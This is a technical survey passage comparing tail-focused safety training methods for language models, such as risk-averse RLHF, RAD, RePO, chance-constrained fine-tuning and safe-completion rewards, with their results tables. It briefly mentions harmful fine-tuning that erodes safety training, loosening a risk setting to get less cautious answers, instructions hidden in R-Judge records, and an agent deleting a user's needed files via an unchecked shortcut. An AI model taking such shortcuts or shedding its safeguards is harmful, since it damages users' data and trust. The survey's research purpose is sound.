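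The evidence for the exact schedule is thin. When the share of outputs used for training began to shrink after one iteration instead of 30, the average reward was slightly higher (1.62 compared with 1.57). None of the four settings in the table trained on the worst share from the start, so the table doesn't show how badly that would go.

Each prompt gets only one answer per batch, so the ranking mostly reflects differences between prompts, and the kept answers will tend to come from the most hostile ones. This method works better for a model that fails reliably on a few prompts than for one that fails occasionally on many.

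### Results on film reviews and toxic text

Chaudhary and colleagues used three text-completion tasks: continuing a film review in a positive tone, continuing a Wikipedia discussion comment without being toxic, and doing the same for a RealToxicityPrompts sentence. Classifiers for sentiment and toxicity supplied the rewards. The models were GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both now very old.

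The group published both the average and the tail for two experiments, with one run of each method. The signs are reversed here so that higher is worse. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of positive or non-toxic human texts, so lower is better.

| Task and model | Training | Average score | Tail score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J | None | 0.06 | 2.67 | 21.58 |
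| Film reviews, GPT-J | RLHF | −1.01 | 1.51 | 22.13 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | Risk-averse RLHF | −1.24 | 1.11 | 23.03 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | None | −3.58 | −1.62 | 174.11 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | RLHF | −4.29 | −2.44 | 147.26 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | Risk-averse RLHF | −4.58 | −2.83 | 155.23 |

Compared with ordinary RLHF, the risk-averse version improved tail reward by about 0.4 in both tasks and average reward by 0.23 and 0.29. The gain in the average is surprising because the method ignores the better answers. Practice on hard prompts may help with easier ones, or the method may simply change the model more. When the target share was lowered from 40% to 20% on film reviews, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76, but perplexity also rose, from 46.3 to 48.6. A fairer test would let the ordinary RLHF model drift until its perplexity matched that of the risk-averse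 model.

The group also trained GPT-2 with three random seeds. On Wikipedia comments, the tail score fell from −1.69 under ordinary RLHF to −2.06, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.06. On film reviews, it fell from 1.16 to 0.44, but the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of that improvement is very uncertain.

In these results, "tail" refers to the prompts that scored worst before the model wrote anything, rather than to the worst outputs. Chaudhary and colleagues averaged the scores of the model's continuations of those prompts. The results show that the method helps on hostile prompts, but not that the most harmful answers became less harmful, because the average could improve even if a few continuations were still terrible.

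The experiments measured fluency and variety but not helpfulness. Variety stayed about the same, but perplexity, the measure of fluency, was worse than with ordinary RLHF in every comparison. One example suggests that the model may also become less consistent with its prompt. The prompt was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment classifier gave this a higher score than the ordinary RLHF model's continuation, but it contradicts what the reviewer had written.

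### One model for several risk levels

In risk-averse RLHF, the developer must choose how large a share of the worst outputs to focus on before training. A tool for doctors might need to focus on the worst 10% of answers, while a tool for novelists could use a broader share and allow more variety. Developers could train a separate model for each tool, but each model would need its own training run and storage.

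In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes the risk level as an input. For each training prompt, the algorithm randomly sets the worst share to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the model generates 32 answers under that setting. Unlike Chaudhary and colleagues, they measure the tail separately for each prompt, so training also targets occasional failures on prompts the model usually answers well.

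The method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, which needs a cutoff score. A small second network learns to predict the cutoff *c* for each prompt and risk level. If *Z* is an answer's harm score, including the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the answer's contribution to the training loss is

$$c + \frac{\max(Z - c,\ 0)}{s}$$

Suppose the share *s* is 10% and the cutoff is 2. Answers that score −5 and 1 both contribute 2, because neither exceeds the cutoff. An answer that scores 5 contributes 2 + 3/0.1 = 32. With a share of 90% and the same cutoff, it would contribute about 5.3. The cutoff rises when more than the chosen share of answers exceed it, and falls when fewer do.

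This keeps the ordinary answers in the update. They all get the same low loss, so the model can learn that they are better than the answers above the cutoff. Risk-averse RLHF discards that information in step 3. When Liu and colleagues trained separate models with each method at fixed risk levels, their own method usually did better.

The risk level also has to affect what the model writes. Describing it in the prompt worked less well than changing the model's parameters. The group's preferred version has five sets of small adjustments to the model's attention layers, which control how tokens influence one another. Another small network turns the chosen risk level into a mixture of the five. For Pythia-70M, a model with about 70 million parameters, these additions increased the parameter count by 1% and the training time by 8%.

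Training a strict model and a loose one and blending their predictions takes less compute, but the blend rarely produces an intermediate behaviour that both models avoid. Suppose the strict model refuses 98% of the time, the loose one complies fully 98% of the time, and each gives a careful partial answer 1% of the time. An equal blend of their log-probabilities gives the careful answer only about 5% of the time, even though that answer may be what a moderate setting should produce.

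### What the adjustable level adds

Liu and colleagues tested the model at risk levels not used in training. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and averaged the scores of the worst 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The table shows the strictest and loosest of these tests for Pythia-70M. Scores for the safety task come from a cost model trained on harm data. For film reviews, the score is the probability that a review is not positive.

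| Share used in training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.83 | 2.38 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Worst 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Worst 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Same share as in the test, separate models | −8.58 | −9.21 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Adjustable, one model | −8.54 | −9.19 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The adjustable model performed almost as well as the separate models, so sharing one set of parameters did little harm. For film reviews, training on the worst 90% gave good results over most answers but left the worst fifth less positive than before training, so the choice of share can matter. But the standard deviations for reviews are mostly above 0.2, so even these large differences are uncertain.

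On the safety task, the adjustable level added almost nothing. The model that always trained on the worst 10% scored within 0.06 of the adjustable one at all four test levels, less than the variation between random seeds. A developer who cared only about safety on this task could just train the strict model. A looser setting might give more helpful answers, but the safety comparison didn't measure helpfulness.

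Liu and colleagues also report that the method works on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the Llama results look odd. Before training, Llama scored only 0.12 to 0.13 better than Pythia-70M on the safety task, although it is more than a hundred times larger and its developer had already trained it for safety. After training at each of the five fixed levels, its score for the worst 20% of outputs was 0.11 better than Pythia-70M's every time. Two such different models would rarely differ by such a constant amount, so the Llama results need an independent check.

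The group doesn't say how a developer should choose the risk level, and notes that other fields don't have an agreed procedure either. An adjustable risk level also creates a new way to misuse a model, because someone could loosen it to get less cautious answers. For medical, legal and emergency uses, the group recommends restricting users to a tested range and logging their choices.

### How RAD constrains the whole distribution

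Both of these methods maximise a tail score directly. Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead keeps average helpfulness as the goal and replaces Safe RLHF's limit on the mean cost. It compares the trained model's cost with the reference model's at each quantile, adds up the improvements, and requires the total to reach at least κ:

$$G_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{reference}}(q)-Q_{\text{trained}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

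The weights *w*(*q*) determine how much each quantile counts, as in a spectral risk measure. For example, linear weights, *w*(*q*) = 2*q*, increase steadily towards the worst answers and are a compromise between the weights for the mean and those for CVaR.

The constraint counts improvements but not deterioration. Let *R*ᵥᵥ be the same kind of total for the quantiles where the trained model is worse. The change in the chosen risk measure ρ is then

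$$\rho_w(\text{reference})-\rho_w(\text{trained}) = G_w - R_w$$

The risk measure is therefore guaranteed to improve by at least κ only if *R* is zero, meaning the trained model is no worse at any quantile that has weight in the measure. If *R* is positive but below κ, some improvement is still guaranteed. If *R* is larger than κ, the model can meet the constraint while its risk measure gets worse.

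Suppose κ is 10 and all quantiles have equal weight. Training lowers the cost by 12 at the first 90% of quantiles and raises it by 20 at the last 10%. The weighted improvements add up to 10.8, so the model passes. The mean cost falls by 8.8, but the average cost of the worst tenth of answers rises by 20. The model would fail with weights for CVaR at 90%, but a similar problem can occur within the worst tenth. If the cost rises by 120 for the worst 1% of all answers and falls by 12 for the rest of the worst tenth, the weighted improvements are again 10.8, and the model passes even though its CVaR rises by 1.2.

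According to *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, *R* typically approaches zero by the end of training. The published results give only the difference between the two totals, so readers can't check this.

### The optimal-transport gradient

To train with this constraint, the algorithm has to work out how a small change in the model would change *G*. Quantiles depend on many answers at once, so this takes several steps:

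1. Both models answer prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes the quantiles of each set of scores.
2. It finds the cheapest way to match one set with the other, a problem known as optimal transport. Matching a trained score *x* with a reference score *y* costs max(*y* − *x*, 0). With equal weights, the cheapest total is exactly *G*.
3. The best match can change abruptly when a score moves slightly, so the algorithm lets each score match partly with several others. This makes the total smooth. A fast procedure called Sinkhorn iteration finds the match by rescaling the rows and columns of a table until they have the right sums.
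4. The smooth total shows how much *G* would gain from lowering each quantile. Each answer then gets credit for every quantile that its cost does not exceed, in proportion to that gain.

Training makes the model more likely to give answers that receive a lot of credit. The least harmful answers receive credit from every quantile, and the most harmful ones from almost none. As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier λ balances this credit against helpfulness.

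This gradient may have a weaker effect on the tail because max(*y* − *x*, 0) is zero where the trained model is clearly worse than the reference, and it stays zero after a small change. Those quantiles therefore produce almost no credit, so training does not directly repair the quantiles that would break the guarantee. It still makes very harmful answers less likely, because they earn less credit than others.

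The second is an approximation in the fourth step. Calculating the exact gradient of a quantile requires dividing by the density of scores around it, but the method omits this division because the density is unknown. Scores are usually sparse in the tail, so dividing by their low density would have increased the gradient there. Without the division, the tail gets less influence than the chosen weights suggest.

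### RAD's mixed results

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, using reward and cost models based on BeaverTails. It ran seven choices of weights with three random seeds each and compared them with Safe RLHF. The reference model's mean cost was about zero, so the paper set Safe RLHF's mean cost limit to −10 to match κ = 10.

The table shows changes in cost relative to Safe RLHF, and negative numbers mean less harm. The units are arbitrary, so only the sign of each change and its size relative to the standard deviation listed after it matter. The weight on the worst 10% follows from the published formulas and settings.

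| Weights | Weight on worst 10% | Safe answers | Change in mean cost | Change in own risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 92% | −7.9 ± 11.2 | −7.9 ± 11.2 |
| Wang | 14% | 96% | −5.7 ± 5.0 | −27.9 ± 15.0 |
| Linear | 19% | 94% | +7.3 ± 7.6 | +0.5 ± 11.6 |
| Power | 27% | 96% | +3.5 ± 6.3 | −9.5 ± 8.7 |
| Exponential | 27% | 96% | −8.2 ± 11.0 | −22.2 ± 10.0 |
| VaR | centred on the 90% quantile | 88% | +66.1 ± 46.7 | +3.0 ± 10.9 |
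| CVaR | 100% | 97% | +12.5 ± 2.8 | −56.6 ± 10.4 |

For comparison, the cost model classified 93% of the Safe RLHF model's answers as safe, and 55% of the answers from the model with plain fine-tuning. The same cost model also guided the training.

CVaR weights clearly lowered CVaR, as intended. The mean cost rose, which this constraint allows because it requires a ten-point improvement in the worst tenth of answers and no improvement in the rest. Uniform weights gave results similar to those of Safe RLHF, as expected when both constraints apply to the mean.

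Training with VaR or linear weights did not lower the corresponding risk measure relative to Safe RLHF. VaR weights also produced the lowest safe share, at 88%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points between seeds. VaR weights are concentrated near a single quantile, so the model can get worse elsewhere with little penalty.

The group also tested on HarmBench, which it had not used in training. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one, or declared a tie.

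| Weights | Wins against Safe RLHF | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Wang | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Linear | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Power | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| VaR | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 28.6% | 24.9% |

The two versions with the least weight on the tail narrowly lost, and the other five won more often than they lost. This supports weighting the tail, but only the power and exponential versions won by a margin clearly larger than the variation between seeds. The advantage of the VaR and linear versions could be due to chance, because the loss rate varies a lot between seeds for both, as does the win rate for VaR. The comparisons also count every win equally, whether a version prevented a catastrophic answer or made a mild one slightly milder.

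Some of the difference may come from the reinforcement-learning algorithm rather than the constraint. RAD used a simpler algorithm than Safe RLHF, with no separate network to predict future rewards. Training Safe RLHF with RAD's algorithm would separate the two effects.

The reward model rated answers from all seven RAD versions as more helpful than those from plain fine-tuning. Compared with Safe RLHF, the versions with VaR, CVaR and linear weights were less helpful, while the other four were about equal. The three less helpful versions include the one with the highest share of safe answers. Power and exponential weights look like a better compromise, with 96% safe answers and no clear loss of helpfulness.

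### Few tail samples make training noisy

All of these methods have to estimate the tail from a limited number of answers, and the estimate gets noisier as the tail gets smaller. In a batch of 128 answers, like those that Chaudhary and colleagues used with GPT-2, few are left after the selection:

| Worst share | Answers kept | Random error compared with the full batch |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52 | 1.6 times |
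| 20% | 26 | 2.2 times |
| 5% | 7 | 4.3 times |
| 1% | 2 | 8 times |

The last column assumes that individual gradients vary about as much in the tail as elsewhere. The problem is worse for large models, because memory limits the batch size. GPT-J was trained with batches of eight answers, so the worst 40% is four answers, rounded up.

Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the noise in their method. For the network that predicts the cutoff, the mean squared error of the gradient is at most

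$$\frac{\ell^2}{B s^2}\left(1+\frac{1}{4N}\right)$$

where *B* is the number of prompts in a batch, *N* is the number of answers per prompt, *s* is the smallest share used in training, and ℓ limits how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. Going from the worst 10% to the worst 1% makes this bound 100 times as large. More answers per prompt barely reduce it, since the term with *N* is already under 1% of the total at 32 answers. Doubling the number of prompts halves it. This is a worst-case bound, and the real error may be much smaller.

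Very rare failures hardly ever appear in training. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a batch of 128 has about a 1.3% chance of containing one. The Wikipedia comment experiment ran for 288 iterations and generated about 37,000 answers, which at that rate would include only three or four such failures. Training on the worst 20% mainly reduces common bad answers, and it helps with rare ones only to the extent that they resemble the common ones.

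Some methods offer partial remedies. RAD combines the samples from all its processors before computing quantiles. Liu and colleagues keep the answers below the cutoff in the update, though these don't directly show how bad the tail is. Chaudhary and colleagues took the schedule in risk-averse RLHF from an earlier algorithm called CeSoR, which also samples difficult situations more often and corrects for this with importance weights. They didn't adopt the extra sampling. Adding it would put more harmful answers in each batch if the developer already has prompts that produce them.

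## How can training limit harm on each prompt, example or token?

Another group of methods compares each answer, training example or token with its own limit, so good results elsewhere can't make up for a bad one. These methods don't estimate the tail of a batch.

### Rectified policy optimisation

Safe RLHF's designers wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but settled for a limit on the average. Peng and colleagues return to the original rule. They prove that maximising reward under it is equivalent to solving

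$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda>0}\ \Big\{-\mathbb{E}[R] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Here *R* is the reward, *C* is the cost, and KL measures drift from the reference model. The last term replaces each cost with its positive part, so making a safe answer even safer does not change the term. If the average positive part is above zero, increasing λ makes the total worse, so only a model with no unsafe answers can solve the problem.

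Each iteration of rectified policy optimisation (RePO) has four steps:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The algorithm divides the answers into safe ones, with a cost of at most zero, and unsafe ones.
3. Safe answers contribute only their helpfulness objective *L*ᵣ to the update. Unsafe answers contribute (*L*ᵣ − λ*L*c)/(1 + λ), where *L*c is the matching objective for cost.
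4. λ grows in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, up to a fixed maximum.

In the update for an unsafe answer, reward and cost have equal weight when λ is 1, and cost has 90% of the weight when λ is 9. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, λ never shrinks, so a run of very safe batches can't relax the penalty. But λ has a maximum, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the practical algorithm. With a finite penalty, training can still favor an unsafe answer if its reward is high enough.

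In the earlier table, RePO left fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF or stepwise alignment, as measured by a cost model that also guided training. Peng and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge safety, mostly on prompts from a different dataset. The helpfulness column gives the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Safe answers, judged by GPT-4 |
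|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Stepwise alignment | −0.19 | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuning on instructions only | – | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Stepwise alignment | +2.90 | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 68.6% |

RePO still ranks first on safety, so its advantage doesn't come only from the shared cost model. But it is far from making every answer safe. GPT-4 judged 28% of the Alpaca version's answers unsafe, while the cost model judged 3.9% unsafe on its own test prompts. The Llama comparison is cleaner, because for Alpaca the group used released versions of the two rival models instead of training its own.

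Cost-model errors near zero also matter more under RePO, since any positive score triggers the penalty. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the way Safe RLHF trains its cost model produces such errors. When people compare two harmless answers, training raises the cost of the slightly less safe one, and many such comparisons can push it above zero. In one of their examples, the cost model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to the advice that someone without a lockpick should call a locksmith or wait.

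Pandit and colleagues' own method trains a cost model on plain safe and unsafe labels, with scores from 0 to 1. It then applies a fixed penalty weight to max(E[*C*] − *d*, 0), where *d* is the limit. This penalty resembles RePO's but takes the positive part after averaging, so answers that score 0 and 0.9, which average 0.45, would together escape it under a limit of 0.5. They chose this because they expect a worst-case limit over all possible answers to make training brittle. The guarantee in their title therefore covers the average cost, not the cost of each answer.

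### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

A model can also lose its safety training later, when someone fine-tunes it for a new task on data that contains harmful answers. To prevent this, Entesari and Fazlyab keep a set of prompts with safe answers and track how much less likely the model becomes to give each one. For prompt *x* and safe answer *y*, the deterioration is

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

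where π_ref is the aligned model before the new fine-tuning and π_θ is the current one. The chance constraint limits the share of the *n* examples that deteriorate by more than a threshold τ:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i>\tau\}\le\alpha$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so at most 5% of the safe answers may lose more than about a tenth of their original probability.

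Training can't follow this count directly. If one example's deterioration falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the count stays the same, so the gradient is zero. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the step with a ramp that is never below it, max(1 + 10(Δ − τ), 0). With τ at 0.1, the ramp simplifies to max(10Δ, 0), and the whole constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\Delta_i,0)\le 0.005$$

With these settings, the chance constraint is a limit on average deterioration that counts improvements as zero, much like RePO's penalty. By Markov's inequality, meeting this limit guarantees that at most 5% of examples deteriorate by more than 0.1. The limit on the average is stricter than the original rule. If 4% of examples deteriorate by 0.2 and the rest don't change, the original rule is satisfied, but the average deterioration is 0.008, which exceeds the limit on the average.

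An exponential curve could replace the ramp and give the worst examples more weight. It would limit the entropic risk, (1/β) log E[exp(βΔ)]. Because the exponential grows quickly, a few large values of Δ can dominate the expectation.

The algorithm corrects the ordinary fine-tuning step only when it has to. Let *d* be the planned change to the parameters, and let *g* be the average of the ramp minus α, which must stay at or below zero. The corrected step is

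$$d^\ast = d-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(\frac{\nabla g\cdot d+\kappa g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},\,0\right)$$

Here κ is the inverse of the learning rate, so the step should leave *g* at or below zero if *g* changes linearly. Suppose the model is at the limit, the planned step is (3, 1), and only movement in the second direction harms safety, so ∇*g* = (0, 1). The algorithm then removes only the harmful movement and takes the step (3, 0). It would not change a planned step of (3, −1). Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step. In practice, the algorithm estimates *g* from small batches, so sampling noise can cause the model to exceed the limit.

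In the main test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful answers from BeaverTails, and half came from an ordinary task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). The table compares the method with SafeLoRA, which removes the parts of a finished fine-tuning update that move the model away from safety. A moderation classifier scored answers to 700 harmful prompts.

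| Model | Version | Share above 0.4 | 90% quantile | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Original | 43.0% | 0.707 | 91.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Aligned | 35.0% | 0.738 | 94.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Fine-tuned, no defence | 54.6% | 0.890 | 97.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Fine-tuned, SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 0.721 | 95.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Fine-tuned, chance constraint | 34.0% | 0.726 | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Original | 43.4% | 0.715 | 99.5% |
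| Qwen-3.5-9B | Aligned | 54.6% | 0.781 | 98.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Fine-tuned, no defence | 67.0% | 0.898 | 98.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Fine-tuned, SafeLoRA | 53.1% | 0.771 | 96.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Fine-tuned, chance constraint | 53.9% | 0.836 | 95.7% |

On the 4B model, the chance constraint prevented nearly all the damage from the harmful data. SafeLoRA did about as well, with differences smaller than the variation between random seeds. On the 9B model, SafeLoRA had lower values than the chance constraint on both harm measures. The chance constraint kept the share above 0.4 at the aligned model's level, but the 90% quantile rose from 0.781 to 0.836, so it didn't stop harm in the tail from increasing.

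One likely reason is that the constraint covers only the probability of fixed safe answers, not what the model writes instead. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own answers in future work. The method also measures deterioration from the aligned model, so it doesn't require reducing the tail that model already has. Ordinary safety training had already raised the 4B model's 90% quantile, and even with the constraint the quantile stayed above the original model's value.

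Protection reduces task accuracy more when the new task is hard. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the aligned 4B model started at 17.0% accuracy and reached 63.3% without a defence, but only 26.7% with the chance constraint. The harmful share was also lower with the constraint, at 36.0% compared with 63.7% without a defence.

### Risk aversion at every token

A score for a finished answer doesn't show which token led the model towards harm. A nested risk measure addresses this by applying a risk-averse rule at each token, working backwards from the end of the answer:

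$$V(s_t)=\Phi_{a_t\sim\pi}\big[C(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Here *s*ₜ is the prompt and the text so far, *a*ₜ is the next token, and *V* is the risk-adjusted cost of continuing. For a finished answer, *V* is the final cost. Φ is a risk measure such as CVaR. If Φ were an ordinary average, *V* would be the expected cost.

For example, suppose an answer has two tokens. The model starts with "Sorry" 80% of the time, which always leads to a cost of 0. It starts with "Sure" 20% of the time, and the next token then leads to a cost of 10 with probability 10% and a cost of 0 otherwise. Now let Φ be the average over the worst 20% of next tokens:

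1. After "Sure", half of the worst 20% costs 10 and the other half costs 0, so *V* is 5.
2. After "Sorry", *V* is 0.
3. At the start, the worst 20% of first tokens are all "Sure", so *V* is 5.

The expected cost is 0.2, and the CVaR of whole answers over the worst 20% is 1. The nested value is higher because it covers only the worst fifth of the worst fifth, which is 4% of all answers. Training on the nested value also discourages "Sure" more strongly, because it assigns "Sure" a cost of 5 instead of its expected cost of 1.

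This effect grows quickly with answer length. If Φ uses the worst 99% of next tokens at each of 200 steps, the nested measure can put all its weight on the worst 13% of answers. With 95% at each step, the figure is about 0.004%. A small change in the per-step percentage can therefore turn mild risk aversion into extreme risk aversion. Entropic risk avoids this problem because its exponentials combine, so applying it at every token gives the same result as applying it once to the total cost.

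Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) brought this idea to language models in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*. The recursion printed in their paper averages over the next token and applies Φ to *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁). But once the model has picked a token, the next text is certain, so Φ would have no randomness to act on. The version above applies Φ to the choice of token, as their training loss does.

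### Risk-aware DPO

For a preferred answer *y*w and a rejected answer *y*l to the same prompt, DPO increases the margin

$$u=\beta\,\big[M(y_w)-M(y_l)\big],\qquad M(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

by minimising −log σ(*u*). *M*(*y*) measures how much more likely the model is than the reference model to give answer *y*. Risk-aware DPO subtracts a further term from the margin:

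$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u-\alpha\beta\,[D(y_l)-D(y_w)]\big)\Big],\qquad D(y)=\sum_t\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s_t)}{\pi(z\mid s_t)}\right)$$

*D* measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's at each position in an answer. The method becomes token-level DPO, an earlier method, if Φ is an average, and ordinary DPO if α is zero. In the more stable of two versions, the algorithm treats *D*(*y*w) as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the new term mainly keeps the model close to the reference along the rejected answer.

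The "risk" in this loss is therefore the risk of drifting from the reference model. The loss contains no harm score, and a harmful answer affects training only if it appears in a preference pair. The experiments measured drift and preference, so they don't show whether severe answers became rarer. They used GPT-2 Large and two Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Models trained with risk-aware DPO generally drifted less than those trained with token-level DPO, and they distinguished preferred from rejected answers about as well or better. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, which adjusts for answer length, the more stable version of risk-aware DPO won 55.7% of comparisons, against 52.2% for the matching version of token-level DPO and 44.7% for ordinary DPO.

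### Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment

Much of the same team applied the idea to safety in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), published in December of that year. The method (RSA) builds on SACPO, the stepwise alignment of Wachi and colleagues. SACPO relies on a property of the best model for a combined goal of reward minus λ times cost. That model's probability for an answer is proportional to

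$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{-\lambda C(x,y)/\beta}$$

Because the two exponentials multiply, developers can train for helpfulness first and for harmlessness afterwards, without adjusting both at once. RSA follows the same order but uses a loss like that of risk-aware DPO:

1. It trains the reference model on pairs that people ranked for helpfulness.
2. It makes the resulting helpful model the new reference and trains again on pairs ranked for harmlessness.
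3. In a variant called RSA(P), it uses a strong safety setting in the harmlessness step, then averages the parameters of the helpful model and the safer model. The developer chooses the mix, which avoids repeated training runs to find the right λ.

SACPO scores whole answers and limits their expected harm, while RSA derives its update from nested risk values for each token. In the harmlessness step, the two differ in practice by RSA's drift term. If the term's weight α is zero, RSA's loss is ordinary DPO with the helpful model as its reference, which is a standard way to run SACPO.

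The theory behind RSA has some flaws. Its formula for the harmlessness step multiplies each token's probability by an exponential that increases with cost, so it would favour harmful tokens unless *C* is read as a safety score. The proof also treats two different helpfulness steps as the same. To reach the best model exactly, the first step would need a drift penalty 1 + λ times as strong as the one in the paper. The algorithm can still work in practice, but because of these flaws, the claim that it controls the tail depends on experiments.

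Zhang and colleagues trained RSA on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Their main evidence about severe answers is a set of boxplots by harm category. They also tested Llama-3-8B on R-Judge, 569 records of interactions in which a model has to recognise unsafe behaviour. Under attacks that hid instructions in the records, the results were:

| Version | Unsafe cases recognised | Safe cases recognised |
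|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| RSA with entropic risk | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| RSA with CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% |

SACPO found more unsafe cases than the original model partly by raising more false alarms. RSA with CVaR improved on the original model in both columns, though it still misjudged half of the safe cases. These results are only indirect evidence about a model's own rare severe outputs, because a model that is better at recognising harm doesn't necessarily write fewer harmful answers.

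### Penalties that depend on severity

All of these methods could use a harm score that grows with severity, but their cost models mainly estimate how likely an answer is to be unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI method that grades severity directly. During reinforcement learning, one reward model gives an answer a safety score *s* and another gives it a helpfulness score *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is *h* × *s*.

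An answer that follows the safety policy gets a safety score of 1, a slight or borderline violation gets something in between, and a severe or clear violation gets 0. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer alternative. These invented scores show how it works for a request that could have a dangerous use:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
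| General overview with safety advice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| More detail, with a slight violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The general overview gets the highest reward. If the reward subtracted a penalty for violations instead of multiplying by the safety score, enough helpfulness could make up for a severe violation. Even with multiplication, helpfulness can make up for a slight one. If the third answer had a safety score of 0.8, its reward would be 0.72 and the model would learn to prefer it. The scale also ends at zero, so a clear but limited violation gets the same reward as a catastrophic one.

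OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an earlier model trained to either comply or refuse, on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Among the answers that broke the safety policy, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the two models differ in many other ways. Also, because these percentages cover only unsafe answers, a model could lower its percentage by producing more mild violations.

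A controlled experiment gives better evidence. It compared two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated answers to prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of answers safe with the new method and 87% with refusal training, and the new method produced a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. But an automatic grader found slightly more violations from the new model on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though the group thinks these violations were mostly minor.

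Safe-completion training still maximises the average reward, so it can favour a style of answering that is more useful but occasionally fails severely over one that is less useful but dependable. For example, a style that earns 0.9 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0 in the other would average 0.891, more than a style that earns 0.6 every time.

### Tail-aware training for agents

That problem becomes more serious when a model acts for its user. An agent that deletes files without checking will usually free up disk space faster, but it may occasionally delete something the user needs. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies cases like this, where the request is harmless and the danger depends on something the agent can find out only by checking.

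They start from GRPO, a common algorithm that makes several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, *z*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. Tail-aware post-training (TAP) adds an exponential weight, based on entropic risk:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}e^{-2z_j}},\qquad A_i=1-G\,w_i$$

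*G* is the number of attempts, and *A* replaces *z* as the training signal. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts. Five take a shortcut, of which four succeed and one ends in disaster. The other three check first, which slightly lowers their reward.

| Attempt | Number | Reward | Signal in GRPO | Signal in TAP |
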